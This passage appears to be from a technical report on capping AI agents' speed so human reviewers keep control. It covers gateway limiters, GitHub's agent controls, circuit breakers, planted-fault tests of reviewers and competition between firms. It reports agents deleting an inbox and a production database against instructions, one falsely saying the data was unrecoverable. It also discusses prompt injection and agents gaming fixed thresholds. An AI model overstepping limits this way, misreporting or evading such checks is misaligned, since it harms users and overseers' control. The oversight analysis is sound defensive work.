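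Pausing the agent and alerting a person is the only response that leads directly to oversight, but it fails if people stop paying attention to the alerts. If 20 agents each reach their cap twice a day during normal work, staff receive 40 alerts a day and will probably learn to press "continue" as readily as Claude Code's users accept its permission prompts.

It also matters what a user must do to continue once an agent reaches a limit. When GitHub's command-line agent reaches a session's spending limit in interactive use, it prompts the user to reset the limit. Docker's agent software instead ends the run when it reaches a budget, with no offer to continue. It displays a message with the limit and the amount used, and someone has to raise the setting before a new run can go further. This extra step makes careless approval less likely, but it also interrupts work that was going well.

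For oversight, it is usually best to delay the agent when it reaches its ordinary cap and pause it when something suggests that a person should look. An agent limited to 21 actions an hour could wait until the cap allows its next action, without alerting anyone. It would pause after 50 actions without a review, or after half an hour of requesting more actions than the cap allows. Staff would get fewer alerts, and each would give a reason. If nobody responds, the agent should stay paused, because resuming automatically would remove the limit whenever nobody was watching.

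Rejection suits a server limit better, because the operator only needs to get rid of the excess traffic. It also suits an action that would exceed a hard limit, such as a payment above the daily allowance. Queues work for actions that remain valid while they wait, such as paying invoices that are due next week.

### Where to put the limiter

A deployer can instruct the agent to make no more than 21 changes an hour, which may reduce how often the agent reaches the cap but can't enforce it. The model would have to keep an accurate count, know the time and continue to obey. It may lose the instruction when software shortens a long conversation, or it may encounter a prompt injection (text on a web page or in an email that tricks an agent into following a stranger's commands).

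The limiter belongs in a gateway, a separate program through which every request must pass. The gateway, not the agent, holds the passwords and keys for the services behind it, because an agent with its own database password could connect directly and skip the count. The agent must also be unable to edit the limiter's settings, reset its count or restart it. Williamson's team had a similar worry about the virus throttle.

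Developers can build the limit into the tools instead, as long as all tools that can do the same thing share one count. A gateway makes sharing the count easier because all the traffic passes through it. nate recommends checking the limit when a request first arrives, before it reaches any tool.

The settings need protection from people as well. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) considers an attacker who changes a maximum of one to "unlimited". GitHub's software computes a fingerprint of the settings when it prepares an automated job and checks it before the job runs, which detects a change made in between. The check doesn't help if the attacker can change the original file and have the software prepare the job again, so GitHub also recommends requiring a second person to review such changes.

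### Spending alerts and hard limits

Companies that provide AI models offer their own limits, some of which don't block requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls for customers whose software uses its models. A spend alert notifies the customer when the month's costs reach a set amount, but requests continue. A hard spend limit, which customers can set for a whole organisation or a single project, makes further requests fail.

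OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed even a hard limit because enforcement is not instantaneous. A hard limit can also interrupt software that customers depend on. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide says that retrying after the limit is reached will not restore access unless someone deals with the limit itself, so an agent that keeps retrying will achieve nothing.

How these controls work has changed over time. In *OpenAI* (2024), Willison welcomed a new monthly cap for projects, above which OpenAI would reject any request. In the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a customer later quoted a notice saying that requests would continue after the budget ran out. Another customer, in *Project limits not being respected*, reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the change and admitted that the documentation was wrong. Both accounts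 come from customers, and the current documentation again describes a hard limit. A deployer should still test the limit by setting it to a few dollars and checking that requests stop.

Rate limits are a separate control that customers can also manage for each project, as OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains. The provider also sets limits for each customer, but these are a poor substitute for the deployer's own. As a customer spends more, OpenAI automatically moves it to a higher tier, which usually raises its rate limits. An increase in an agent's activity could therefore raise its cap without anyone checking whether reviewers can keep up.

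A monthly spending limit does little to control an agent's pace. If each action costs one cent in model use, a $100 limit allows 10,000 actions, and the agent could take them all on the first day.

Netlify's *Limit AI usage on your team* (2026) describes a web hosting company's cap that stops running agents and blocks new ones when a team reaches it. This controls the bill well, but it may leave a task half done. A deployer can reduce that risk by setting an alert at 80% of the limit and blocking new tasks at 90%, so that running agents have some budget left to finish.

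### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines many of these controls in a working product. It lets the maintainers of a software project run agents as automated jobs, for example to label bug reports or suggest corrections to documentation. A workflow is the description of one such job, and a run is one occasion on which it is carried out. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* and GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026) give the following defaults:

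| Control | Default | Can maintainers change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that one user can start | No limit unless maintainers set one, of up to ten in a window of up to three hours | Yes |
| Agents at work at the same time | One for each AI engine | Yes |
| Length of the agent's work | 20 minutes | Yes |
| Spending on AI models | $10 a run, and $50 per workflow in any 24 hours | Yes |
| New issues, comments and pull requests | One of each per run | Yes |
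| Delay between assigning one agent and the next | 10 seconds | No |
| Delay between starting one further workflow and the next | 5 seconds | No |
| Approval by a person | None unless maintainers require it | Yes |

When someone reports a bug, the software first checks whether that person has started too many runs recently. The run then joins two concurrency groups, sets of runs that have to take turns. One is specific to the workflow and the bug report, and the other covers every workflow that uses the same AI engine, such as GitHub's Copilot. If a developer updates a pull request while an agent is still examining the old version, GitHub's *Concurrency Control* says the new run cancels the old one. Runs for bug reports are not cancelled this way.

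The agent then has read-only access to the project and never holds the password that would let it make changes directly. If it wants to post a comment or propose new code, it writes a request to a file. After it finishes, a separate job with the necessary permissions reads the file, checks the number of requests of each type, removes unsafe content and carries out what remains. Under GitHub's specification, the software rejects the whole batch if requests of any one type exceed their maximum. An agent that asks for four new issues when the limit is three gets none. This is stricter than allowing the first three, but it prevents an arbitrary part of a faulty plan from going ahead.

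The separate job can also carry out the agent's requests in order and skip any that depend on a failed request. But GitHub notes that this does not undo requests that already succeeded, so the system can still leave work half-finished.

The maximums on outputs are especially important where agents can start other agents. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. The fifth round alone would start 243 agents. With a maximum of one, each round adds only one. GitHub also prevents many loops by not letting the issues and comments that a workflow creates trigger other workflows. Its documentation is inconsistent about how many further workflows a run may start by default. The page on rate limits gives the number as one, while *Safe Outputs* gives it as three. Maintainers who care about the difference should set the number themselves.

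The rate that a maximum per run allows also depends on how often the workflow runs. If each run takes two minutes and only one agent works at a time, a workflow with a maximum of one comment per run can still post 30 comments an hour. At 50 cents a run, the daily spending limit would stop it after 100 comments. Under GitHub's specification, the spending limit doesn't apply to runs that a person starts by hand or with a command, on the grounds that it would block something the person meant to do. People who can edit the project are also exempt by default from the limit on runs per user, although they can make mistakes or have their accounts stolen.

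Most of these controls protect servers and budgets. GitHub says the delays are meant to spread the load, and nobody can review an agent's work in the ten seconds before GitHub assigns the next one. Separating the request for a change from the change itself is more useful for oversight. Because nothing in the project changes while the agent works, a person could examine the complete list of requests before any takes effect. Maintainers can require human approval for sensitive operations, but they can also let the software merge code automatically.

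GitHub leaves approval optional because, according to its specification, requiring it for everything creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. The specification also accepts that an agent may stay within every limit and still post plausible but unsuitable content. *Example*, GitHub's guide to maintaining projects with agents, advises matching the rate of production to the time available for review. It reports that maintainers who found the default pace too high usually made the agents run less often instead of switching them off. The guide gives no figures, but this is what one would expect if the work was useful and people couldn't read all of it.

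### Tiered circuit breakers

GitHub's limits stay the same however the agents behave, but a circuit breaker can leave agents alone in normal conditions and slow them sharply when there are signs of trouble.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose circuit breakers for markets in which many agents trade and work together. They worry that a group of agents could develop abilities that none of its members has, or that one failure could quickly set off others. Automated monitors would watch for volatility and for signs such as these:

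- a rapid increase in how often agents deal with one another
- one group of agents taking an unusual share of computing power or other resources
- agents creating new tools at an unusual rate.

The response would depend on how serious the problem was. For the least serious problems, the system would raise the cost of each transaction or impose rate limits on particular agents or parts of the market. For the most serious, it would pause all non-essential activity everywhere. A local response does less damage if the alarm is false, but it may come too late if the problem has already spread.

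A halt would automatically send the problem for analysis. The market could return to full operation only after the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained. Tomašev and colleagues also want the system to track work that agents have delegated, so that a pause applies to the agents doing that work. They call for safe restart procedures in case the analysis shows that the halt was unnecessary.

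They do not give numbers for the thresholds or define which activity is essential. A single company could fill in those details for its own agents. In the earlier example, 20 agents share an allowance of 420 actions an hour, and their three reviewers receive about 42 escalations. A breaker for them might work like this:

| Trigger | Response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations arrive at more than 54 an hour for 15 minutes | Halve every agent's cap | Escalations stay below 30 an hour for an hour |
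| The oldest case has waited for an hour | Pause low-priority agents | Reviewers have cleared the queue and know why it grew |
| Several agents make the same serious mistake | Pause all agents except those on a list of essential ones | A named person has found the cause and contained it |

The first trigger and its condition for resuming use different numbers because a breaker that slowed the agents at 54 escalations an hour and released them at 53 might switch on and off repeatedly. Agents that return with full token buckets and a long queue could immediately produce another burst, so they should start with empty buckets, discard expired actions and run at half speed for the first hour. The list of essential agents has to exist before the emergency, while there is time to debate it.

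Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. If a breaker trips at 100 transactions a minute, agents that keep to 99 can still complete more than 142,000 a day. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this and recommend triggers that change and that participants can't see. But honest deployers can't plan around a rule they don't know, and they may have trouble challenging a halt they think was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to publish the ordinary caps, so that agents can respect them, and keep only some of the breaker's triggers secret.

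Companies have already built the simpler parts of such a system. OpenAI's hard spend limits and GitHub's maximums stop activity at a fixed number within one customer's account or one project. Tomašev and colleagues propose measures for a future network of agents and acknowledge that many of them "are yet to be fully developed in practice". A deployer could build the breaker in the table from its own logs because it controls all 20 agents. In a market of agents from many companies, whoever runs the breaker would need to see activity across all of them and have the authority to slow other companies' agents.

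## Testing whether the cap leaves people in control

A limiter can hold 20 agents to exactly 420 actions an hour while their reviewers miss most of the faults. To find out whether the reviewers are in control, the deployer has to give them faults it knows about, count how many they catch, and time how long they take to stop an agent.

### Planting faults in the review queue

The test has four steps:

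1. Collect faults from the agents' past mistakes and add some subtle ones, such as a refund slightly above what company policy allows.
2. Insert them among ordinary cases on ordinary working days. If a reviewer approves a planted action, the software must block it so that it never takes effect.
3. Record which planted faults the reviewers reject, and also how many sound cases they reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.
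4. Repeat the test at a lower and a higher cap, with the same reviewers and equally difficult faults. Alternating the caps from week to week prevents practice from favouring whichever cap comes last.

Reviewers should know that the deployer runs such tests, but not when. The planted faults also have to be rare, because people find targets more easily when targets are common. The three reviewers in the earlier example receive 42 escalations an hour, or 336 in an eight-hour day. At five planted faults a day, about 1.5% of their cases, planting 50 would take ten days. Planting all 50 on one day would raise the share to 13% and probably make the reviewers look better at catching faults than they are.

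Suppose the deployer tests three caps with 50 faults each and gets these results:

| Cap per agent | Escalations per hour | Planted faults caught | Likely range of the true catch rate | Real faults missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 actions an hour | 28 | 43 (86%) | 74% to 93% | 0.6 |
| 21 actions an hour | 42 | 40 (80%) | 67% to 89% | 1.3 |
| 28.5 actions an hour | 57 | 33 (66%) | 52% to 78% | 3.1 |

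The last column assumes that 2% of escalated cases contain real faults and that reviewers catch these as often as planted ones. On these figures, raising the cap from 21 to 28.5 increases the work done for the deployer by 36% and more than doubles the number of missed faults.

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for luck in a small sample. A rough version is easy to compute. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted faults, then:

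margin of error ≈ 2 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 40 out of 50, that gives about 11 percentage points either way. The table uses the Wilson method, which is more accurate when the catch rate is close to 0% or 100%. Even if the reviewers caught all 50 faults, they might still miss about 6% of such faults in the long run.

Fifty faults are enough to reveal very poor review but not to choose between similar caps. The catch rates at 21 and 28.5 actions an hour differ by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the difference could be chance. The deployer would need about 150 faults at each cap to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Setting a minimum catch rate may be more practical. If the minimum is 70%, catching 40 out of 50 faults is inconclusive because the true rate could still be lower. Catching 160 out of 200 is the same rate, but the larger sample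 narrows the range to between 74% and 85%, which is above the minimum.

The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges. If one of the three reviewers is much weaker than the others, the result depends heavily on who received the planted cases. Real faults may also be harder to recognise than the ones the deployer thought to plant.

The test also doesn't measure how many faults never reach a reviewer. In the example, agents escalate only a tenth of their actions. The deployer should also plant some faults earlier, among the agents' proposed actions, to see whether the software escalates them. If it escalates 60% of those faults and reviewers catch 80% of the ones they receive, reviewers catch only 48% overall.

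### Timing the stop

A reviewer who spots a fault still has to stop the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. To check for effective control, the deployer can run a drill in which an agent repeats a harmless mistake on dummy records, and measure the time from the first faulty action to the last.

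Suppose the deployer runs ten drills, with a median time of 12 minutes and a slowest time of 55. The 20 agents together take seven actions a minute, so if they all have the same fault, they would complete 84 faulty actions in the median case and 385 in the slowest. The deployer should plan for the slowest case and run some drills at lunchtime and at night. If nobody watches the agents between 6pm and 8am, they can take 5,880 actions in that time under the same cap.

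### Warning signs between tests

A deployer can't run a full test every week, but its ordinary records can indicate when to run one early. Each of these signs can also have a harmless explanation:

| Sign | What it may indicate | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest case in the queue keeps getting older | Cases arrive faster than reviewers finish them | One difficult case is waiting for outside information | Arrivals and completed reviews, hour by hour |
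| Time per review falls | Reviewers are skimming to keep up | The cases have become easier, or reviewers have learned the work | The catch rate for planted faults |
| Reviewers approve almost everything | They approve by habit | The agents rarely make mistakes | A careful second review of a random sample |
| The deployer raises the cap after every complaint | The people who want more output are setting the cap | The deployer has hired more reviewers | Whether anyone tested the new cap |

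The approval rate is much more informative when compared with the fault rate in the random sample. If 2% of sampled cases are faulty, careful reviewers should approve about 98% of the cases they review. Over 20 working days, the team in the example reviews 6,720 cases, of which about 134 would be faulty. If reviewers approved 99.9%, they rejected only seven, so they missed at least 127 faulty cases.

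Small increases in the cap add up. Four increases of 10% take it from 21 actions an hour to almost 31, past the 30 at which the queue grows without limit. Each increase may look reasonable to a manager dealing with an angry customer. Requiring a repeat of the planted-fault test before each increase would at least make someone look at the reviewers' results.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

A deployer can also test a cap by working out what it would have changed in past incidents. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people can install on their own computers and connect to email and other services. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails anyway.

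Willison (2026) quotes her explaining that her inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's record of the conversation, and that the instruction to wait disappeared in the process. A screenshot shows that at 6:00pm she asked what the agent was doing, and by 6:03 she had told it to stop in several different ways. The agent carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer.

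Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue lost her entire inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that she lost more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete them.

Suppose it deleted 200 emails in the five minutes between her first message and her arrival at the computer. With a cap of one deleted email a minute, she would have lost about five. A cap works well in this kind of case because the owner noticed the fault almost at once and only needed time to reach the machine.

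The cap would have had to count emails. A limit of one command a minute might have saved nothing, because one command in the screenshot was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. The cap would also have had to be outside the conversation, or the agent could have lost it along with the instruction to wait. It would have helped only because Yue was watching. If she had been asleep for eight hours, an agent deleting one email a minute could have removed 480.

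Restricting the agent's permissions would have protected her better, even while she slept. She wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her email but not to delete it.

Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, where it worked well. The fault appeared only with the volume of her real inbox, so a deployer needs to test at working load, ideally on a full-sized copy. Practising how to stop the agent might also have helped. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop"; the messages in the screenshot were longer.

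### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change the working system. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

A cap on commands would have made almost no difference. Gizmodo describes a single unauthorized command. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) says it ran at 4:26am and removed every table. Even with a limit of one command a day, the agent could still have run it. Lemkin found out only afterwards, so slower work wouldn't have given him a chance to step in.

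A cap on changed records might have blocked the command, but only if the limiter counted deleting a table as a change to every record in it. The deletion of about 2,400 records would then have exceeded a limit of 100 an hour. In that case, the cap would have worked by refusing one very large action, and it would have worked the same way on a slow agent.

Replit responded by changing what the agent could do. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the company began separating development databases from production ones. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can't modify a production database. However, when a user publishes an application, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the production one. These can include deleted tables and columns, so someone still needs to check the changes before publishing.

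The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the deleted data, but he recovered it. Deployers should themselves practise restoring from a backup, because neither a cap nor the agent's word will show whether that works.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost a fortune in 2012 through trading software that used no AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an update that a technician failed to copy to one of eight servers. Old code on that server didn't register when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending new orders to the market.

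From 212 customer orders, the software produced more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. An execution is a completed trade. Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so the average was about 1,480 executions a second, each costing Knight roughly $115. Under different caps, the same 45 minutes would have gone like this:

| Cap | Executions in 45 minutes | Loss at $115 each |
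|---|---|---|
| None | More than 4 million | More than $460 million |
| 100 a second | 270,000 | $31 million |
| 10 a second | 27,000 | $3.1 million |
| 1 a second | 2,700 | $310,000 |

A cap of ten executions a second would have prevented more than 99% of them but still allowed 27,000 unwanted trades. The cap would have made the mistake affordable, but no person could have reviewed the trades as they happened, so nobody would have had control over individual trades.

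The estimate assumes that the cap applied to executions. But a broker controls the orders it sends, and one order can lead to several executions or none. If each order led to two, a cap of ten orders a second would have allowed 54,000 executions. The SEC's order gives the number of orders only as "millions", although an SEC press release puts it at more than 4 million.

It also assumes that each execution would have cost the same. Knight's own trades moved prices, by more than 10% in 37 stocks, so fewer trades would probably have cost less each. The assumption about time may overstate how much the cap would have helped. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, and they might have taken longer to notice it at less than a hundredth of the speed. If the fault had run for a full six-and-a-half-hour trading day, a cap of ten a second would have allowed 234,000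 executions, at a cost of about $27 million.

Staff also needed to know what to do with the time. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technicians looked for the cause while the software kept running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there as well. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A stop drill would have exposed that gap before the firm lost any money.

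A tight cap on all trading would have been impractical for Knight, whose router handled at least 1% of American share trading. Two other limits would have fitted the business better:

- Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with the customer orders that came in. Once the software had bought the shares a customer wanted, this check would have blocked any more orders on that customer's behalf, at any speed.
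- Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to any automatic control. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

### Harm that a cap lets through

Replit's agent did its damage in one step, but an agent can also do harm too gradually to set off an alarm. Suppose an agent makes 200 refunds a day and rounds each one up by €0.40. After 250 working days, the company has lost €20,000. A cap of 100 refunds a day would halve the annual loss but wouldn't help anyone notice the overpayments. The deployer would probably find them sooner by comparing total refunds with what customers were owed.

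Some harm is visible only across many cases. An agent handling discount requests might refuse 10% of customers in one district and 20% in another, with a plausible reason each time. A reviewer may agree with every decision, whether they have three minutes for each case or thirty. To notice the difference, someone has to compare the refusal rates. The same problem arises when an agent splits one large purchase into ten small ones.

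The deployer can test for this by planting a pattern instead of a single fault. For example, it might add 20 refunds that each look acceptable but all go to the same address, and see whether anyone connects them. If three reviewers share a queue, each may see only six or seven of these refunds, days apart, so the connection is easy to miss even without time pressure.

Publicly reported incidents may make caps look more or less useful than they are. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases mostly record dramatic failures, including Yue's and Lemkin's, while companies find subtler ones internally and rarely report them. These databases therefore can't show what share of all failures a cap would have limited.

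### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described so far compares people overseeing the same AI agent with and without a speed cap, and there may be no published experiment that does. Anthropic's test of permission prompts didn't vary the pace, and the time-pressure experiments by Mäntylä and colleagues didn't involve agents.

This gap is part of a wider one in research on AI agents. Zhu and Cai reviewed evidence available up to the end of August 2026 and found that researchers had documented agents' growing range of actions more convincingly than recovery from errors or independent checks on results. They chose representative studies rather than searching systematically, so they may have missed a relevant experiment.

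A good study would randomly assign experienced reviewers to oversee the same agent at different speeds, with the same kinds of planted faults. Researchers would measure the share of faults caught, the time taken to stop the agent, the harm done by then, the sound actions rejected and the useful work completed. Without the last two measures, a cap could look successful because the agent did very little.

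The study would also have to separate the effect of a slower pace from the effect of fewer cases. If everyone reviews for four hours, the people with a capped agent see fewer cases and may do better only because they are less tired. Another comparison should therefore give everyone the same number of cases, however long they take. If the cap helps only when it reduces the number of cases, the deployer could limit cases per shift instead and let the agent run faster. A further group could oversee the uncapped agent with extra reviewers or an automated checker, since those are the alternatives a deployer would consider.

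Such a study would take about 60 people most of a working week each. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 66% and 80% takes about 150 faults in each of two groups if every result is independent. But people differ in skill, so ten faults shown to one person provide less information than one fault shown to each of ten people. With a modest allowance for this, researchers would need about 290 faults per group, or roughly 30 people who see ten each. If faults make up 1.5% of cases, each person has to review about 670 cases to see ten faults, which takes 33 hours at three minutes a case.

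A deployer could do something similar at much lower cost, because its reviewers are already handling real cases. It could choose each week's cap at random from two or three values and plant faults throughout. After several months it would know how its reviewers perform at each speed. If a few companies were willing to publish their results, they would help others choose a starting cap.

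## Whether a cap survives faster competitors

A company may abandon its speed cap because a competitor's agents work faster, even if it has measured how well its reviewers perform at each speed. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman expects companies run by AI to operate much faster than companies run by people, which would create a strong incentive to hand decisions over to AI. The strength of that incentive depends on how much a company earns by working faster and who pays for the mistakes.

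### A two-firm game

Suppose two firms compete for the same customers, using agents that answer enquiries and take orders. Each firm can cap its agents at a rate its reviewers can follow or let them run at full speed. The table gives each firm's monthly profit in units of €10,000, with the firm's own profit first and its rival's second:

| | Rival keeps its cap | Rival drops its cap |
|---|---|---|
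| Firm keeps its cap | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm drops its cap | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps its cap, the firm earns 4 without a cap and 3 with one. If the rival drops its cap, the firm earns 2 without a cap and 1 with one. The firm earns more without a cap either way, and so does the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop their caps and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept them.

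A firm that drops its cap wins business worth 2 from its rival because customers get quicker answers, but it loses 1 through mistakes its reviewers no longer catch. If both firms drop their caps, neither gains business overall, and each still loses 1 through mistakes.

A firm always gains exactly 1 by dropping its cap, whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty above 1 (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) makes keeping the cap the better choice. If an inspector catches one violation in five, the fine has to exceed 5, or €50,000 for each month without a cap. A penalty too small to deter the firms leaves them worse off than no penalty. With an expected penalty of 0.8, both still drop their caps, and each keeps 1.2 instead of 2.

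### When a voluntary cap holds

Neither firm needs a penalty if its own mistakes cost it more than speed wins. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Case | Both capped | Only one uncapped: that firm, its rival | Both uncapped | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 each | 4, 1 | 2 each | Both drop their caps |
| Speed wins business worth only 0.5 | 3 each | 2.5, 2.5 | 2 each | Both keep their caps |
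| Mistakes cost the firm 2.5 | 3 each | 2.5, 1 | 0.5 each | Both keep their caps |
| Mistakes cost only outsiders | 3 each | 5, 1 | 3 each | Both drop their caps |
| Customers punish a firm that drops its cap alone | 3 each | 2.5, 1 | 2 each | Each keeps its cap if it expects the other to |

The second case applies to work where customers barely notice speed, such as a monthly report. The third applies to a firm whose agents change its own accounts or production database, because the firm has to repair whatever they break. Such firms have reason to cap their agents even if nobody else does.

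When mistakes harm only outsiders, the firms have no reason to want a common rule, since they earn 3 each with or without caps. An agent that posts false product reviews could be an example. Demand for a cap would have to come from the people the agent harms.

In the last case, a firm that drops its cap alone loses customers who dislike the risk, but once both firms have dropped their caps, those customers have no capped firm to switch to. The outcome is therefore stable if both firms keep their caps or if both drop them. If each firm can show that it is keeping its cap, they may not need a penalty.

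The table also applies only if a firm knows what its mistakes cost. If they cost 2.5 but half of the damage stays hidden for years, managers compare a cost of 1.25 with business worth 2 and drop the cap. Zechner's account of code that slowly becomes unworkable describes this kind of delay.

Firms that compete month after month may be able to keep a promise even in the original game. Suppose each keeps its cap until it notices that the other has stopped, and then drops its own for good. Cheating earns an extra 1 a month until the rival notices and costs 1 a month from then on. Let *d* be the value a firm puts on next month's profit relative to this month's, and *k* the number of months before the rival notices. Keeping the promise pays if:

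*d*^*k* ≥ ½

A firm in a steady market might set *d*, the weight it gives next month's profit relative to this month's, at 0.99. It would then still have reason to keep its promise to cap speed even if cheating went unnoticed for five years. If it sees a 10% chance each month that new technology will end the competition altogether, *d* falls to about 0.89, and the promise holds only if the rival notices cheating within six months. That could be difficult, because a cap sits inside a firm's own software and outsiders see only how quickly the software replies. A third firm that never made the promise can also take business from both.

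The model leaves out the possibility that speed creates new business. If fast agents let both firms serve customers they would otherwise turn away, both may earn more without caps. A cap would then need a justification other than the two firms' profits, such as the harm that mistakes do to other people.

### Shared resources and speed

Reid and colleagues make a related argument about resources that several organisations' agents share, such as water in a reservoir or capacity on a power line. An organisation that tells its agents to take less soon loses out to others whose agents take more. They conclude that voluntary restraint doesn't work and that the rules of the shared environment have to enforce the limit.

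Reid and colleagues support this with GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models drew on a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. Given neutral instructions, the models usually used it up quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues also cite Leibo and colleagues, who point out that agents may take more when they see others taking too much. These simulations show how models behave with little guidance, not how companies behave when they can set a policy, watch one another and lose customers.

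The argument applies to speed when agents compete for a limited supply that is first come, first served. Suppose a theatre puts 500 tickets on sale at noon. One reseller caps its agent at one ticket a minute, and another reseller's agent buys 100 a minute. The tickets sell out within five minutes and the capped reseller gets about five of them, so the cap changes who gets the tickets but doesn't protect anyone.

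A cap that protects the firm's own work remains effective when competitors are faster. If a shop caps its agent at 21 refunds an hour, fewer faulty refunds go out before someone notices, however fast a rival shop pays refunds. The shop may lose customers to quicker service, but it keeps this protection. A fishery is different because the rival catches the fish that a careful boat leaves behind.

People's attention can be a shared resource. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a free software project can review 20 proposed changes a day, and five companies each limit their agents to submitting four. If a sixth company's agents submit 200, the volunteer is overwhelmed. The project therefore needs its own limit on each sender, even if other companies cap their agents.

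Reid and colleagues note that shared resources don't have to collapse. Earlier research found that communities can sustain them through monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated violations. In the two-firm game, a first sanction below 1 won't deter a firm on its own, but it can if the firm expects the next one to be larger.

### The speed race in share trading

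Share trading offers the best evidence of what competition does to speed, because exchanges record the time of each order to a tiny fraction of a second. Economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that traders race to be fastest because of the way exchanges process orders. A modern exchange handles each order the instant it arrives and, among orders at the same price, puts the earliest first, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work.

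Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00, and public news then raises their value to £10.03. The firm sends a message to withdraw its offer while other traders send orders to buy. The firm loses £30 to the fastest buyer unless its message arrives first. A lead of a millionth of a second is enough, so each firm always has a reason to be slightly faster than its rivals. The survey calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to invest in speed or lose money on its outdated offers, and investors pay through a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

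Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Their records included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could see who lost each race. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) summarises their findings for shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Each share had about one race a minute, and a typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for most of the wins and losses.

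*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) puts the resulting cost at about half a basis point, or £50 on every £1 million traded, which is small for one investor but adds up to a large sum across a whole market. The survey also reports that early studies found algorithmic trading had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices more informative, so a rule that slowed all trading might reduce that cost but also lose some of these benefits.

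More competition raised the speed a firm needed to capture the profits but didn't end the race, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Budish and his co-authors proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and matches them all at once. If the interval were a tenth of a second, a lead of 100 microseconds would matter only for news that arrived in the last 100 microseconds. For all other news, traders would have to compete on price. Major exchanges had not adopted the idea as of 2024, probably in part because an exchange that changed alone would risk losing its fastest customers to the others.

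IEX, an American exchange, tried a milder remedy. It delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of fibre-optic cable. This gives IEX time to update certain orders to match new prices elsewhere before a fast trader can exploit the old ones. IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and handled only about 2% to 3% of American share trading in the following years. A slower exchange can therefore survive among faster ones, even with a small share of the market. The delay isn't the only possible cause of that low share, since for years IEX also didn't pay the rebates that larger exchanges used to attract orders.

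TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015. It delayed orders that would trade immediately and exempted certain orders that offered a price and waited. Traders with exempt orders could therefore withdraw an outdated offer while a buyer's order was still waiting. Two studies disagree about the effect on everyone else:

- Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), found that the delay helped fast traders on Alpha avoid losses but raised trading costs in the market as a whole.
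- Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence that Alpha's redesign had changed trading costs across the market.

Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the delay's effect is harder to isolate. Still, a delay that exempts some participants gives them an advantage, so a marketplace that slowed most agents but exempted "trusted" ones would shift business to the companies behind the exempt agents. A delay on one exchange can also move activity to another. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay concentrates the best-informed traders on the faster exchange.

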